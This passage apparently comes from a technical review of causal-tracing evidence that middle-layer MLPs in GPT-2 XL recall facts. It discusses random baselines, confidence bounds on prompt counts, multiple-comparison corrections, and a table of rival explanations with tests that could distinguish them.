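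The same question applies to the key–value reading of MLPs that Zhang and colleagues describe. Any MLP with two matrices, trained or not, outputs a weighted sum of the second matrix's vectors, so being able to write a layer in this form is not evidence that it stores facts.

Another baseline is to pick components of the trained model at random. Wang and Veitch used randomly chosen attention heads to show how easily an optimized edit can succeed, and Hase and colleagues showed the same for ROME by comparing layers. The equivalent test for a trace is to compare the restored window with windows of the same width elsewhere, on prompts that weren't used to choose the restored window.

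### How many prompts are enough

Chance in the choice of prompts can also put a layer on top, and Asiaee gives several bounds on this kind of error. The simplest applies to a score between 0 and 1, averaged over n prompts, when the experimenter fixes n in advance:

half-width = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here δ is the accepted chance that the true average lies outside the interval. With 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the half-width is √(3.69/2000), or 0.043.

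A gain in probability can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of a probability itself, so the half-width doubles to 0.086. Meng and colleagues' gain of 8.7 points at layer 15 would then have an interval from about 0.1 to 17.3 points, which barely excludes zero. If the true gain is the 6.5 points implied by their appendix, the interval includes zero.

Layer 15 was also the best of 48 layers at the last subject token. For such searches, Asiaee recommends the standard correction of dividing δ by the number of candidates. Dividing by 48 raises the half-width to 12.3 points, and the interval around a gain of 8.7 points would need about 2,000 prompts to exclude zero.

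This doesn't mean the early site is a fluke. The bound assumes nothing about how much the gains vary, so it allows for the worst case. Meng and colleagues' own intervals are much narrower. Asiaee also gives a bound that narrows when the scores vary little. With 2,000 prompts, this method gave a half-width of about 0.005 for attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, compared with 0.070 for a cruder method.

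Both figures hold even if the experimenter checks the results after every prompt and stops at any time. With the simple formula, someone who keeps running prompts until the interval looks convincing will be wrong more often than δ. Using the cruder method to allow for this raises the half-width at 1,000 prompts from 0.043 to 0.095.

Asiaee's score for a restoration is the share of the clean behaviour it recovers, with negative values counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. This keeps the score within the required range, but it can hide harm. If restoring a component helps on half the prompts and hurts by the same amount on the other half, its average effect is zero, but its average score is positive. Experimenters who use this score should also report how often the restoration made things worse.

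In the tests on GPT-2 small, statistical certainty did little to exclude rival explanations. Asiaee tested five sets of heads, ranging in size from 3 to 13. Restoring the smallest set recovered 96.4% of the clean behaviour on average, and restoring the largest recovered 97.2%. With the narrower bound, about 100 to 120 prompts were enough to certify that each set recovered at least 90%. More prompts would make the estimates more precise, but every set would still pass the 90% threshold.

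The certified number also depends on the interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half the units from one layer of an image classifier and swapped some of the remaining units' values between images. The best reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee therefore presents the method as a way to estimate an effect, not to determine whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure.

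### Rivals to recall in the middle MLPs

There are at least six rival explanations to Meng and colleagues' claim that middle-layer MLPs recall facts. For each one, the table gives a prediction that would distinguish it and the state of the evidence. The evidence is for GPT-2 XL unless another model is named.

| Rival explanation | Distinguishing prediction | Have experiments excluded it? |
|---|---|---|
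| The noise creates the peak | The peak fades under token replacement | No. Zhang and Nanda could hardly see it |
| The layer came out on top by chance | The peak moves when the prompts change | Largely. It recurs near layer 16 in Zhang and Nanda's smaller set |
| The wiring creates the early site | It disappears when every token can see the whole name | Partly. It is weaker in LLaDA but still there |
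| Early attention retrieves the fact | Restoring attention works at least as well as restoring MLPs | Mostly, but not in Qwen |
| Other routes can supply the answer | The answer survives when the middle MLPs are corrupted in a clean run | No. Geva and colleagues' similar test measured related words, not the answer |
| The MLPs only complete the name | Later modules supply the city | No, except for athletes' sports in another model |

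The last rival explanation is the hardest to exclude because it predicts the same result as recall in almost every test so far. It fits the results of the ordinary trace, the severing test, and Saynova and colleagues' traces of generic text, and it predicts the same result as recall in the proposed scrubbing test. The later modules in this explanation could be the attention heads that Geva and colleagues found linking subjects to answers.

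Nanda and colleagues' extracted MLP layers rule out the rival explanation only for athletes' sports. For landmarks, an experimenter could test new names, as Sutter and colleagues did. The experimenter would use the states of some Seattle landmarks to find a direction that changes "Seattle" to "Paris", then apply it at the last subject token of Seattle landmarks not used in the search. If the MLPs have supplied the city, the states of different Seattle landmarks should share something that the direction can change. If the states hold only the landmarks' identities, there is no reason to expect a direction found on one group to work on another.

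The experimenter would need to run this test before and after the middle layers. Some names contain clues to their location, so a direction might carry over to new landmarks even in the first layer. If the middle MLPs recall the city, the direction should carry over much better after those layers than before them. The experimenter should also repeat the test with those MLPs frozen at their corrupted outputs, since attention in the same layers could have supplied the city instead.
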